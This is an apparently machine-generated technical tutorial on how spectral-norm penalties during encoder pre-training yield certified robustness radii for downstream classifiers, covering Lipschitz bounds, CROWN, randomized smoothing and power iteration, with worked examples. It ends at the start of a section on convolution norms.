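# Spectral-norm regularization of pre-trained encoders and the certified robustness of classifiers built on them

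## Encoders, downstream classifiers and certified radii

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph, into a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that summarises it. Suppose a company trains an encoder on a large collection of images and offers it through an interface. A carmaker sends in its pictures of traffic signs, receives a feature vector for each, and trains a small "downstream" classifier on those vectors to tell a stop sign from a speed limit. The carmaker can query the encoder but can't see its weights, and the company has no access to the classifier. Qu, Jia and Gong (2023), in *REaaS*, study this arrangement under the name "encoder as a service", with traffic-sign recognition as one of its safety-critical uses. If f is the encoder and g is the downstream classifier, the predicted label of a picture x is g(f(x)).

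Spectral-norm regularization trains the encoder f so that a small change to the picture can change the feature vector only a little. The label from a classifier built on those features should then stay the same, and under the right conditions one can prove that it does.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. They found one every time, usually too small to see. They named the altered images adversarial examples. The 2012 image-recognition network AlexNet labelled a series of unrelated pictures as ostriches after changes averaging about 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise is a far weaker test. Noise that made handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly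 classified, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large left none.

One of their experiments resembles the carmaker's situation. They took a large network trained on about ten million unlabelled YouTube images, froze its weights, and trained a car detector on its last-layer features. Small changes to the pictures caused the detector to miss the cars. In the notation above, an adversarial example is a picture x + δ, with δ small, for which g(f(x + δ)) differs from g(f(x)).

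The carmaker could test its system by attacking it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a fast way to generate attacks and added the resulting examples to the training data, a defence now known as adversarial training. But a failed attack shows only that this particular attack found nothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points to a series of heuristic defences that looked sound until somebody tried a stronger attack. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that adversarial training also searches only approximately for the worst perturbation around each training image, so the loss it minimizes is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. A proof of robustness has to cover every perturbation up to a stated size, including those that no existing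 attack would find.

### What a certificate measures

For a classifier h and an input x, a certified radius is a number R such that

h(x + δ) = h(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R.

‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Cohen and colleagues note that when pixel values lie between 0 and 1, a perturbation of length 1 can change one pixel from black to white or shift each of a thousand pixels by 8 of the usual 255 steps.

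A certified radius is usually smaller than the distance to the nearest image that the classifier labels differently, and may be much smaller. A better proof method may give a larger radius for the same classifier. The certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same within the radius, not that the label is correct. Brau and colleagues note that if the classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the certificate only guarantees the same mistake throughout the neighbourhood.

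Measures for a whole test set therefore bring in correctness. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that have the right label and a certified radius of at least r. The average certified radius, or ACR, is the mean radius over the test set, with every misclassified input counted as zero. Take five invented inputs:

| Test input | Predicted label | Certified radius | Contribution to ACR |
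|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | right | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | right | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | right | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| E | wrong | 0.6 | 0 |

Certified accuracy at radius 0 is 80%, which equals clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed inputs). It falls to 60% at radius 0.25, because A's certified radius is only 0.1, then to 40% at 0.5 and 0% beyond 0.8. The average certified radius (ACR) is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 0) / 5 = 0.34. This equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, which is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.34.

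The average certified radius (ACR) depends on whether the zero for input E is counted. The formula in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) counts misclassified inputs as zeros. Qu and colleagues describe ACR in their main text as an average over correctly classified inputs, which would give 0.425 here. But their appendix equates ACR with the area under the curve, which is correct only if misclassified inputs are included as zeros.

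### Lipschitz constants and spectral norms

The Lipschitz constant of a function F is the smallest L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂ for all x and x′.

If an encoder has a Lipschitz constant of 2, perturbing any image by a distance of 0.1 in any direction shifts its feature vector by at most 0.2.

The Lipschitz constant of a matrix is called its spectral norm. It is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and it equals the matrix's largest singular value. For example, the matrix A with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 0) to (2, 1), a stretch of about 2.24, and sends (1, −1) to itself, a stretch of 1. It stretches (1, 1) the most, sending it to (3, 3), so its spectral norm is 3. A network layer that computes Wx + b has the spectral norm of W as its Lipschitz constant, because the bias b cancels when one output is subtracted from another. The common activation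 function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

Multiplying the spectral norms of a deep network's layers gives an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, but the bound can be loose. For example, let a second matrix B have rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Its spectral norm is also 3, but it stretches vectors most along (1, −1), which A leaves unchanged. Applying both matrices multiplies every vector by 3, while the product of their norms is 9.

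### Two ways of computing a radius

Computing the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example is impractical for all but very small networks. For ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm stays fast as the network grows. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, cite an exact solver that can take several hours for a network of 300 neurons. Practical methods instead compute a guaranteed lower bound on the distance.

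Bound propagation computes a certified radius from the weights. CROWN, the version introduced by Zhang and colleagues, fixes a radius around the input and computes, layer by layer, the range of values that can enter each neuron. Within that range, two straight lines bound the activation function from above and below. For instance, if the value y entering a ReLU lies between −1 and 3, the output lies between y and 0.75(y + 1). Substituting the lines for the activations, from the last layer back to the first, bounds every class score between two linear functions of the pixels, and a short formula gives the extremes of a linear function over a ball. If the lower bound on the predicted class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score, no perturbation within that radius can change the label. The final step is to search for the largest radius that passes this test.

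The result is deterministic, and in 2018 CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. The slack between the lines and the real activations makes the result conservative, so CROWN can fail to certify an input that is safe. Its bound is still usually tighter than one based on weight norms alone, which ignores the shape of ReLU and, Zhang and colleagues warn, can be very loose. The carmaker cannot run CROWN on the encoder, whose weights are on the company's server, but can run it on g alone. This yields a radius in feature space, which the REaaS system of Qu and colleagues is designed to convert into a radius for the picture.

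Randomized smoothing needs no weights. It starts from any classifier, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, and returns the label that wins the vote. The guarantee is for this voting classifier and not for the original one. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the winning class has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up has p_B, the vote cannot change within

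R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The proof asks which classifier, among all those that match the observed probabilities, would be the easiest to fool. With two classes the answer is one whose boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the perturbation. Moving the input by δ lowers its winning probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), and this stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

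This two-class radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), is also the usual shortcut when there are many classes, because p_B can never exceed 1 − p_A. It can give a smaller radius than the full formula, for example 0.64 instead of 0.73 when σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05. When no class reaches half of the vote, the shortcut certifies no radius, while the full formula can still give a positive one (*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, 2025).

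Because p_A cannot be computed exactly for a neural network, one estimates a lower confidence bound from a sample of votes, and the resulting radius is valid except with a small error probability. Qu and colleagues use 100,000 noisy copies and an error probability of 0.001. The method places no conditions on the network. Cohen and colleagues used it in 2019 to reach a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 on ImageNet, which was too large for every other certified defence of the time. However, a client who smooths the whole chain g(f(x)) has to send every noisy copy through the company's encoder.

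Smoothing also exposes a weakness of ACR, because the radius climbs steeply as p_A approaches 1. With σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.76 to the radius. Sun and colleagues work out a case with two equally common classes and 200 noisy copies per input. A classifier that gives every input the same label, and so gets half of the test set wrong, reaches an ACR of 0.913, while one that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every input reaches 0.909. With 100 copies, the second classifier scores higher. Their paper covers only smoothing, but a constant classifier also keeps its label at any distance under a deterministic certificate, so ACR for either kind of certificate is best read alongside the certified accuracies.

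### Where the idea came from

Brau and colleagues credit Battista Biggio, a co-author of their tutorial, and his collaborators with finding the same fragility independently of Szegedy's group, in support vector machines as well as neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues added a first account of it in terms of norms. They bounded a network's sensitivity by the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants and calculated upper bounds for the eight weight layers of AlexNet, which range from 2.75 to 11. The product of these bounds, ignoring the normalisation layers, is roughly 790,000. They noted that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, since it may be loose, whereas a small enough bound rules them out. They also suggested penalising these bounds during training, in the hope that the network would do better on new data.

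Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, added the squared spectral norms of the layers to the training loss. They aimed to improve accuracy on unseen data, not to certify robustness. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in a hundred classes, a network trained in large batches reached 69.7% test accuracy with the penalty, compared with 63.9% without it and 67.1% with ordinary weight decay, which shrinks all the weights. In small batches, weight decay was slightly ahead.

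In that work, the network is trained end to end on one labeled task, so training can widen the gap between the score of the predicted class and that of its nearest rival. A large certified radius requires both a wide gap and a small Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues warn that a network with a constant of 1 gives correct certificates that are close to zero if its training ignored the gap. A company that trains an encoder has no class scores to separate, since it does not know whether its clients will want to classify traffic signs or X-rays. It can limit how far the features move, but an encoder that maps every image to the same vector would meet that goal perfectly and be useless to every client. This raises the question of how much robustness the company can build into the encoder f before the downstream task is known, and how much must come from the classifier g.

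## How a bound on the encoder becomes a certificate for the classifier

The robustness of the carmaker's system depends on both its own classifier g and the company's encoder f. The carmaker can work out how far a feature vector can move before g changes the label. The company can work out how far, at most, f moves that vector per unit of change in the picture. Dividing the first number by the second gives a certified radius for the picture.

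### From feature space to the picture

Let z = f(x) be the feature vector of a picture x. A feature-space radius R_F is a certified radius for g alone, measured on the feature vector:

g(z + η) = g(z) for every η with ‖η‖₂ < R_F.

Here η is any shift of the feature vector, whether or not a real picture could cause it. If somebody now perturbs the picture by δ, the definition of the encoder's Lipschitz constant L gives

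‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂.

Whenever ‖δ‖₂ is less than R_F / L, the right-hand side is less than R_F. The feature vector then stays inside the ball on which g always gives the same label, so g(f(x + δ)) = g(f(x)). The picture has a certified radius of at least

R = R_F / L.

This radius can be smaller than necessary for two reasons. The encoder may stretch perturbations of this particular picture by less than L, and the nearest feature vector with a different label may be one that no nearby picture produces. The certificate is still valid in both cases. It is also valid if L is overestimated, so a company that knows only an upper bound on L can use that bound instead.

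An underestimate would invalidate the proof. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) describe CLEVER, which samples gradients near an input and extrapolates to the largest one. They write that its estimates are often tight but that it provides no formal certificate.

The derivation uses only R_F from g. In the REaaS system of Qu and colleagues, the client can obtain R_F by running CROWN on g or by smoothing g, that is, adding noise to the feature vector instead of the image. Smoothing has a small probability of error, and dividing R_F by L does not increase it.

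### The exact radius of a readout

A readout is a downstream classifier with a single linear layer, and its feature-space radius has a simple formula. The readout gives class k the score s_k = w_k · z + b_k, where w_k is a vector of weights and b_k a constant, and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose that class c wins. Shifting the feature vector by η changes the lead of c over a rival k by (w_c − w_k) · η. For a shift of a given length, the lead shrinks fastest when η points directly against w_c − w_k, and it then shrinks by ‖w_c − w_k‖₂ · ‖η‖₂. The shortest shift that brings k level with c therefore has length (s_c − s_k) / ‖w_c − w_k‖₂, which is the distance from z to the flat boundary between the two classes. The closest boundary sets the radius:

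R_F = the smallest value, over all rivals k, of (s_c − s_k) / ‖w_c − w_k‖₂.

This is exact in feature space, because a shift only slightly longer than R_F, in the right direction, does change the label.

The closest boundary is not always the one with the second-highest-scoring class. Suppose the readout's score for "stop" is 1.0 higher than for "speed limit" and 1.8 higher than for "yield", and the corresponding weight differences have norms of 1 and 3. The boundary with "speed limit" is then at a distance of 1.0 / 1 = 1.0 and the boundary with "yield" at 1.8 / 3 = 0.6, so R_F is 0.6.

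Brau and colleagues give a more general certificate, which divides the gap between the top two scores by √2 times the Lipschitz constant of the whole score function. The √2 appears because a shift of length ε in the score vector can lower the top score by ε/√2 and raise a rival score by the same amount, which narrows the gap by √2 · ε. Applied to the readout alone, their formula never gives a larger radius than the exact formula, since ‖w_c − w_k‖₂ is at most √2 times the spectral norm of the readout's weight matrix. In the example, a weight difference of norm 3 means the matrix has a spectral norm of at least 3/√2. The general formula then certifies a radius of at most 1.0 / 3, or about 0.33, while the exact formula certifies 0.6.

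### Bounding the encoder layer by layer

That leaves L. Computing it exactly is NP-hard in general, as Luo and colleagues report, so a company needs an upper bound that it can calculate. The simplest bound follows the perturbation through the network. Layer j multiplies its input by a matrix W_j, adds a bias and applies an activation function with some Lipschitz constant α_j. Two inputs to the layer that lie a distance d apart give outputs at most α_j · ‖W_j‖₂ · d apart, where ‖W_j‖₂ is the spectral norm. These outputs are the inputs to the next layer, so the factors multiply. For n layers,

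L ≤ (α₁ · ‖W₁‖₂) · (α₂ · ‖W₂‖₂) · … · (α_n · ‖W_n‖₂).

If every α_j is at most 1, one can drop the activations and keep the norm product, ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · … · ‖W_n‖₂.

Qu and colleagues leave this condition out. They write the encoder as a chain of linear transformations with no activation functions. Taken literally, that chain would collapse into a single linear map. The bound still holds for ReLU networks, because ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, derive the same product and state the condition, as an assumption that the activation's derivative never exceeds 1.

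Some popular activations break the assumption that an activation's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Luo and colleagues list constants of about 1.1 for Swish and 1.13 for GELU, two smooth alternatives to ReLU. In an encoder with twelve GELU layers, the factor missing from the norm product could reach 1.13¹², or about 4.3, so a radius computed from that product alone could be 4.3 times larger than the proof supports. Yang and colleagues themselves use GELU in a small demonstration network. Leaving out the factor matters little when the norms serve only as a training penalty, but it would matter in a certificate.

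The bound also depends on how the layers are connected. In a residual network, each block adds its input back to its output, computing x + φ(x). Luo and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant of such a block by 1 plus the constant of φ. Ten blocks in which φ has a constant of 0.5 therefore give a bound of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Multiplying the constants of φ alone, ignoring the shortcuts, would wrongly give about 0.001. Standard self-attention, the core operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so no product of norms can bound it.

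A plain ReLU encoder whose three layers have spectral norms of 3, 2 and 2 has a norm product of 12. With the R_F of 0.6 from the traffic-sign example, the certified radius is 0.6 / 12 = 0.05.

Suppose the company trains a second encoder with a penalty that reduces the norms to 1.5, 1.2 and 1.0, for a product of 1.8. The penalty also pulls the classes closer together, and the carmaker's new readout has an R_F of 0.3. The certified radius is still 0.3 / 1.8, or about 0.167, more than three times the old one, because the bound on L has fallen by a factor of nearly seven while R_F has only halved.

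### Why small features are not enough

Reducing the norm product does not always increase the certified radius. If the company halved the weights and biases of the first encoder's last layer, the features would be half as large and the norm product would drop from 12 to 6. But the carmaker would then need readout weights twice as large to get the same scores. The leads between the classes would stay the same while the weight differences doubled, so R_F would fall from 0.6 to 0.3. The certified radius would be 0.3 / 6 = 0.05, the same as before.

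The same happens with any scaling factor c and any type of classifier. Multiplying all features by c multiplies every distance in feature space by c, including the distance to the nearest boundary once the classifier has adjusted to the new scale. R_F and L are both multiplied by c, so their ratio does not change. Yang and colleagues give this as their reason for not trying to control the length of the feature vectors during pre-training, since a readout trained later can undo any overall rescaling. However, a strong penalty on the readout's weights could prevent this adjustment, and a client who smooths in feature space also has to rescale the noise.

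A small norm product alone is therefore no evidence of a robust encoder, because robustness depends on the margin relative to L. If the carmaker had scaled the first encoder down until its norm product was 1.8, R_F would still have been 0.09. The second encoder has the same norm product but an R_F of 0.3, and this difference accounts for the whole improvement in the radius. The penalty increases the certified radius when it shrinks the encoder's largest stretches by more than it shrinks the distances between classes.

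### How loose the product can be

As the matrices A and B showed earlier, the norm product overstates the stretch when successive layers stretch different directions most. This can make the certified radius much smaller than it needs to be, and the effect grows with depth. Consider two layers without biases, the first with matrix diag(2, 0.5) and the second with matrix diag(0.5, 2). The first doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the second layer does the reverse. Together they return every vector unchanged, so the spectral norm of the pair is 1, but the product of the two norms is 4. If R_F is 0.6, the certified radius is 0.15 using the norm product and would be 0.6 using the true constant. Ten such pairs in a row still return every vector unchanged, but their norm product exceeds one million. Adding a ReLU between the two layers of a single pair leaves its true constant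 at 1.

The slack in a real network depends on how its layers' most-stretched directions align. Luo and colleagues report a 2018 calculation by Virmaux and Scaman for very wide layers in which these directions are independent and random. Each junction between layers then transmits only about 1/π of the stretch that the product assumes, so for eight layers the norm product would be too large by a factor of π⁷, or roughly 3,000. The calculation also requires each layer's largest singular value to be much larger than the others, and Luo and colleagues caution that the directions in real networks are not independent. The figure therefore illustrates how quickly slack can build up with depth, but one can't use it to correct a certificate. If a square weight matrix stretches all directions equally, misalignment adds no slack, which is one attraction of the orthogonal layers that some robust networks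 use.

LipSDP, which Luo and colleagues also cover, gives a tighter bound by solving an optimisation problem that bounds the layers jointly, but it takes much more computation. Qu and colleagues use the norm product only as a training penalty and compute the certificates with CROWN.

The certificate can also be loose for a reason that a tighter bound on L cannot fix. Suppose a linear encoder has the matrix diag(4, 1), and the readout uses only the second feature, with an R_F of 0.6. The encoder's constant is exactly 4, so the certified radius is 0.15. But the readout ignores the feature that is stretched by 4, so the real distance to the boundary is 0.6. A training penalty that reduced the 4 to 1 would raise the certified radius fourfold, to 0.6, without moving the boundary. Part of any gain in certified radius from spectral-norm regularization may therefore reflect a tighter certificate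 rather than a more robust classifier.

Bounding the encoder and the readout together would avoid this loss, as CLEVER is meant to do for each pair of classes. But the bound differs for every readout, so the company could not compute it before its clients had trained theirs.

### A local version of the bound

L describes the worst stretch anywhere, including among inputs that look nothing like a photograph. Lemma 1 of Yang and colleagues replaces it with the worst stretch near the picture in question. The local stretch at a point y is the spectral norm of the Jacobian J(y), the matrix of partial derivatives that describes how each feature responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Take a correctly classified picture of class c, and a perturbation δ, no longer than some budget ρ, that makes a readout without biases choose class k. The lemma states that

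‖δ‖₂ ≥ cos θ · ‖f(x)‖₂ / M(ρ),

where θ is the angle between the feature vector and w_c − w_k, and M(ρ) is the largest value of ‖J(y)‖₂ among all points y within ρ of x.

If δ changes the prediction from c to k, the lead of c over k must fall to zero or below along the straight line from x to x + δ. At each point y on the line, the lead can fall by at most ‖w_c − w_k‖₂ · ‖J(y)‖₂ per unit of distance, and ‖J(y)‖₂ is at most M(ρ). The length of the line, ‖δ‖₂, must therefore be at least the initial lead divided by ‖w_c − w_k‖₂ · M(ρ).

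With the biases set to zero, cos θ · ‖f(x)‖₂ is the distance from the feature vector to the boundary with class k. For example, a feature vector of length 2 with a cosine of 0.3 lies 0.6 from that boundary. The numerator is therefore the readout's feature-space radius for one rival, and taking the smallest value over all rivals makes the lemma a local form of R_F / L. With the biases restored, as in the paper's appendix, the distance is still the score difference divided by the norm of the weight difference.

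The local bound is harder to use than the global one because the lemma covers only perturbations up to the budget ρ. Let R_F be 0.6 again, and suppose the Jacobian's norm reaches 2 within a distance of 0.1 from the picture and 4 within 0.2. For ρ = 0.1, the formula gives 0.6 / 2 = 0.3, which exceeds the budget, so the certified radius is only 0.1. For ρ = 0.2, it gives 0.6 / 4 = 0.15, which is within the budget, so the certified radius is 0.15, three times the 0.05 from the global norm product of 12.

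Certifying the larger radius requires finding the largest Jacobian norm in a ball around each picture, and a search that misses the worst point produces an invalid certificate. With the global bound, the company could publish one number, and clients could then certify any picture with no further queries. The lemma also requires a continuously differentiable network, which excludes ReLU because of its kink at zero, though Luo and colleagues describe generalised gradients that cover such cases. But a local constant can exist where a global one does not. Self-attention, for example, has a finite constant within any ball of inputs, although the known bounds grow with the length of the input sequence.

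Yang and colleagues use the lemma to decide what to penalise, not to compute certificates. They target the Jacobian norm because the angle depends on a readout that does not exist yet and the length of the features is a matter of scale. Searching the whole ball for the largest Jacobian norm at every training step would take too much computation, so they first replace it with the norm at x. This loses the guarantee, because an encoder can be flat at x and steep nearby. They then bound the norm at x by the product of the layers' spectral norms, which also bounds the Jacobian norm at every other input, including those in the ball. They use this product to build a penalty that is easier to train with.

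### One bound for every task

Deriving the norm product requires neither labels nor the client's classifier, so the company can calculate the bound as soon as it has trained the encoder. A carmaker classifying traffic signs and a hospital classifying X-rays can each divide their own R_F by this same bound. If either client retrains its classifier, its R_F changes but the bound stays the same.

The same independence limits what the bound can promise, because how large an R_F a client can reach depends on where the encoder has put the client's classes. Take two pictures x and x′ to which the classifier gives different labels. The label is constant within R_F(x) of the first feature vector and within R_F(x′) of the second. These two balls cannot overlap, since a point in both would need two labels. It follows that

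R_F(x) + R_F(x′) ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂,

whatever type of classifier the client trains and however it trains it. If the two pictures are to have equal radii, neither feature-space radius can exceed half the distance between the feature vectors, and neither radius from the global bound can exceed half that distance divided by L.

In the best case, a readout reaches this ceiling. Yang and colleagues analyse an idealised layout in which all pictures of a class share one feature vector of length 1 and the classes lie as far apart as possible. They show that, for this layout, gradient descent from small initial weights approximately aligns each class's weight vector with its feature vector. Substituting this into the formula for R_F gives half the distance between two classes, which is about 0.745 for ten classes. But such layouts arise in networks trained on the classes they have to separate, and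 an encoder that a company trained for unknown clients is not guaranteed to produce one.

Suppose instead that the company trained its encoder mostly on animals, and that a stop sign and a speed limit sign end up only 0.02 apart in feature space. Even with the low norm product of 1.8, no classifier can use this bound to give both pictures a certified radius above 0.02 / (2 · 1.8), or about 0.006, even though the pictures may differ in thousands of pixels. Scaling the features up would not help, because L would grow by the same factor. A stronger spectral-norm penalty may push the signs' features even closer together, reducing both accuracy and the certified radius.

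## Penalising spectral norms during pre-training

A company that wants robust clients needs an encoder that keeps different pictures apart and still has a small norm product. Qu and colleagues put both aims into one training objective. For a mini-batch of m pictures, where ℓ(i) is the ordinary pre-training loss on picture i, training minimises

(1/m) · (ℓ(1) + … + ℓ(m)) + λ · ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · … · ‖W_n‖₂.

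The coefficient λ sets the weight of the penalty and defaults to 0.00075 in REaaS. The penalty depends only on the encoder's weights, so it is compatible with almost any pre-training method. Qu and colleagues use it with the self-supervised method MoCo and with ordinary supervised learning. Their small encoder has four convolutional layers, each followed by a ReLU, and one fully connected layer. It maps a 32 × 32 pixel image to a vector of 256 numbers.

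### One training step

MoCo is short for Momentum Contrast, the method of *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019). It needs no labels. For each picture, the training program makes two altered copies by random cropping, flipping and colour changes. The encoder has to give the two copies similar feature vectors, and to make both of them unlike the vectors of other pictures. The loss for one picture is

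ℓ = −log( e^(s₊/τ) / (e^(s₊/τ) + e^(s₁/τ) + … + e^(s_K/τ)) ),

where s₊ is the similarity between the two copies and s₁ to s_K are the similarities between the first copy and K stored vectors from other pictures. The temperature τ controls how much a small difference in similarity matters. Suppose τ is 0.5, the two copies have a similarity of 0.9, and two stored vectors have similarities of 0.1 and −0.2. The fraction is then 0.76 and the loss 0.27. If the similarity of the two copies were only 0.5, the loss would be 0.53.

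This loss rules out the useless encoder that maps every picture to the same vector. All similarities would then be equal, and with 1,000 stored vectors the loss would stay at log 1,001, or about 6.9.

Each training step in REaaS starts with 512 images and two augmented copies of each. The encoder processes one copy, and the momentum encoder, a second network with the same architecture, processes the other. The total loss is the average of the 512 losses plus λ times the product of the estimated spectral norms of the encoder's layers. The gradient of this total updates only the encoder's weights. The momentum encoder's weights then move slightly towards the encoder's, which makes them a slowly changing average of the encoder's past weights. Finally, the momentum encoder's 512 new feature vectors replace the 512 oldest in the queue of stored vectors.

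For supervised pre-training, the company adds an output layer to the encoder and trains the whole network on labelled pictures. The loss ℓ(i) is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. The penalty is the same product over the encoder's layers. After training, the company discards the output layer and keeps the encoder. Qu and colleagues do this only on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 small labelled pictures, because their other pre-training set, STL10, has only 5,000 labelled training pictures.

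### A product or a sum of squares

The penalty of Yoshida and Miyato is a sum over all L layers of the network, including the last:

(λ/2) · (‖W₁‖₂² + ‖W₂‖₂² + … + ‖W_L‖₂²).

Yang and colleagues stop the sum at layer L − 1 because layer L is the readout, which the client will replace anyway. They call this spectral penalty on representations "rep-spectral". They start with the product of the norms and replace it with the sum to make the gradients easier to compute.

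Replacing the product of the norms with the sum of their squares is reasonable because a small sum guarantees a small product. This follows from the fact that the geometric mean of the squared norms never exceeds their arithmetic mean. The reverse does not hold, because two layers with norms of 4 and 1 have the same product as two with norms of 2 and 2, but their squares add up to 17 instead of 8. Penalising the sum therefore favours layers with equal norms, which penalising the product does not.

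To see how each penalty acts on the weights, we need the gradient of σ, the spectral norm of a single weight matrix W. Let v be the unit vector that W stretches most and u the unit vector in the direction of Wv. These are the top singular vectors, and σ = uᵀWv is the largest value of this expression over all pairs of unit vectors. If W changes by a small matrix E while u and v stay fixed, the expression changes by uᵀEv. The best u and v also turn slightly, but this has no first-order effect because they maximize the expression. So σ changes by uᵀEv to first order, and its gradient is the matrix uvᵀ.

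The two penalty gradients follow from the chain rule. If P is the norm product, then for layer j

gradient of λ · P = λ · (P/σ_j) · u_j v_jᵀ,

gradient of (λ/2) · (σ₁² + … + σ_n²) = λ · σ_j · u_j v_jᵀ.

Both push along the same matrix u_j v_jᵀ, and they differ only in how hard they push. For the product, the strength depends on the norms of all the other layers. The following table gives it for five layers with equal norms, before multiplication by λ:

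| Norm of each layer | Norm product | Push from the product | Push from the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,024 | 256 | 4 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.5 |

When the norms fall from 4 to 1, the push from the sum penalty becomes four times weaker and the push from the product penalty 256 times weaker. The product penalty is therefore very strong while the norms are large and has almost no effect once they are near 1. At a norm of 4, the product penalty with REaaS's λ of 0.00075 gives a push of 0.192 on each layer, while the sum penalty with Yoshida and Miyato's λ of 0.01 gives 0.04. At a norm of 1, the sum penalty gives the larger push, 0.01 compared with 0.00075.

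A value of λ that suits five layers may be unusable for ten. If ten layers each had a norm of 4, the product would push on each with strength 4⁹, or about 262,000. The product and the sum also differ when the norms are unequal. For two layers with norms of 8 and 2, the product pushes with strength 2 on the first and 8 on the second, so it pushes harder on the layer whose norm least needs reducing, whereas the sum pushes harder on the layer with the larger norm.

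Yang and colleagues also consider penalising the logarithm of the norms, which would turn their product into a sum exactly. The gradient with respect to σ_j would be 1/σ_j, which grows as the norm shrinks. They decide against this penalty because of the extra computation.

With both penalties, a step along uvᵀ lowers the top singular value and leaves the others unchanged. Weight decay instead penalises the sum of all squared singular values, so it shrinks the matrix in every direction, which Yoshida and Miyato warn may lose important information about the input. The gradient does not exist if two singular values tie for the largest, but Yoshida and Miyato dismiss this case, arguing that rounding errors prevent exact ties.

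### Power iteration

The penalty needs only the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix W, and computing all of them at every step would be slow. Power iteration finds the largest one by repeated multiplication. It starts with a vector v of length 1, computes u = Wv, then computes Wᵀu and rescales it to length 1 to get the next v. Each round increases the component of v along the direction that W stretches most, relative to the other components, so v turns towards that direction. The length of Wv is the current estimate of the spectral norm.

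If W has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1) and the starting vector is v = (1, 0), then Wv = (2, 1), and the first estimate of the spectral norm is the length of Wv, √5 ≈ 2.236. Multiplying Wv by Wᵀ gives (5, 1), which becomes (0.981, 0.196) when rescaled to unit length. Applying W again gives (1.961, 1.177), so the second estimate is 2.287. The true value is √(3 + √5) ≈ 2.288.

The method converges quickly here because the other singular value is only 0.874. Each round multiplies the unwanted part of v, relative to the wanted part, by (0.874/2.288)², or about 0.15. A gradient step that subtracts 0.1 · uvᵀ from this matrix would lower the norm from 2.288 to 2.188 and leave the other singular value unchanged.

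*Fast Approximate Spectral Normalization for Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives two conditions for power iteration to work: the largest singular value must be strictly larger than the second, and the starting vector must have some component along the top direction. For the matrix diag(3, 1), starting at (0, 1) would always return 1 instead of the true norm, 3. A random start avoids this in practice. A small gap between the top two singular values can slow the convergence of v but has little effect on the norm estimate. If the second value is 99% of the first, v may take hundreds of rounds to settle, but any mixture of the two directions gives an estimate within 1% of the norm.

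The estimate never exceeds the true spectral norm, because W stretches no unit vector by more than its spectral norm. It can therefore be used in a penalty but not in a certificate, which needs an upper bound.

Weights change little from one training step to the next, so the last v is a good starting point for the next estimate. Yoshida and Miyato reuse it and find one round per step sufficient. Yang and colleagues go further and suggest, for example, one round every 10 weight updates when the learning rate is small. They compared a round every 20 updates with exact norms at every update and found little difference in performance. The settings in the main experiments were:

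| Source | Penalty | Strength | Power iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | norm product of the encoder | 0.00075 | 10 rounds per mini-batch |
| Yoshida and Miyato | half the sum of squares, all layers | 0.01 | 1 round per update |
| Yang and colleagues, on the image network ResNet18 | half the sum of squares, without the readout | 0.01 | 1 round per 24 updates |

The training schedules also differ. Qu and colleagues pre-train for 500 epochs, or passes through the data, with a learning rate of 0.06. On 100,000 images, this takes about 98,000 steps and nearly a million rounds of power iteration for each layer. Yang and colleagues apply the penalty only during the last 20% of supervised training on ResNet18 and the last 10% of training with Barlow Twins, another self-supervised method.

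### The norm of a convolution

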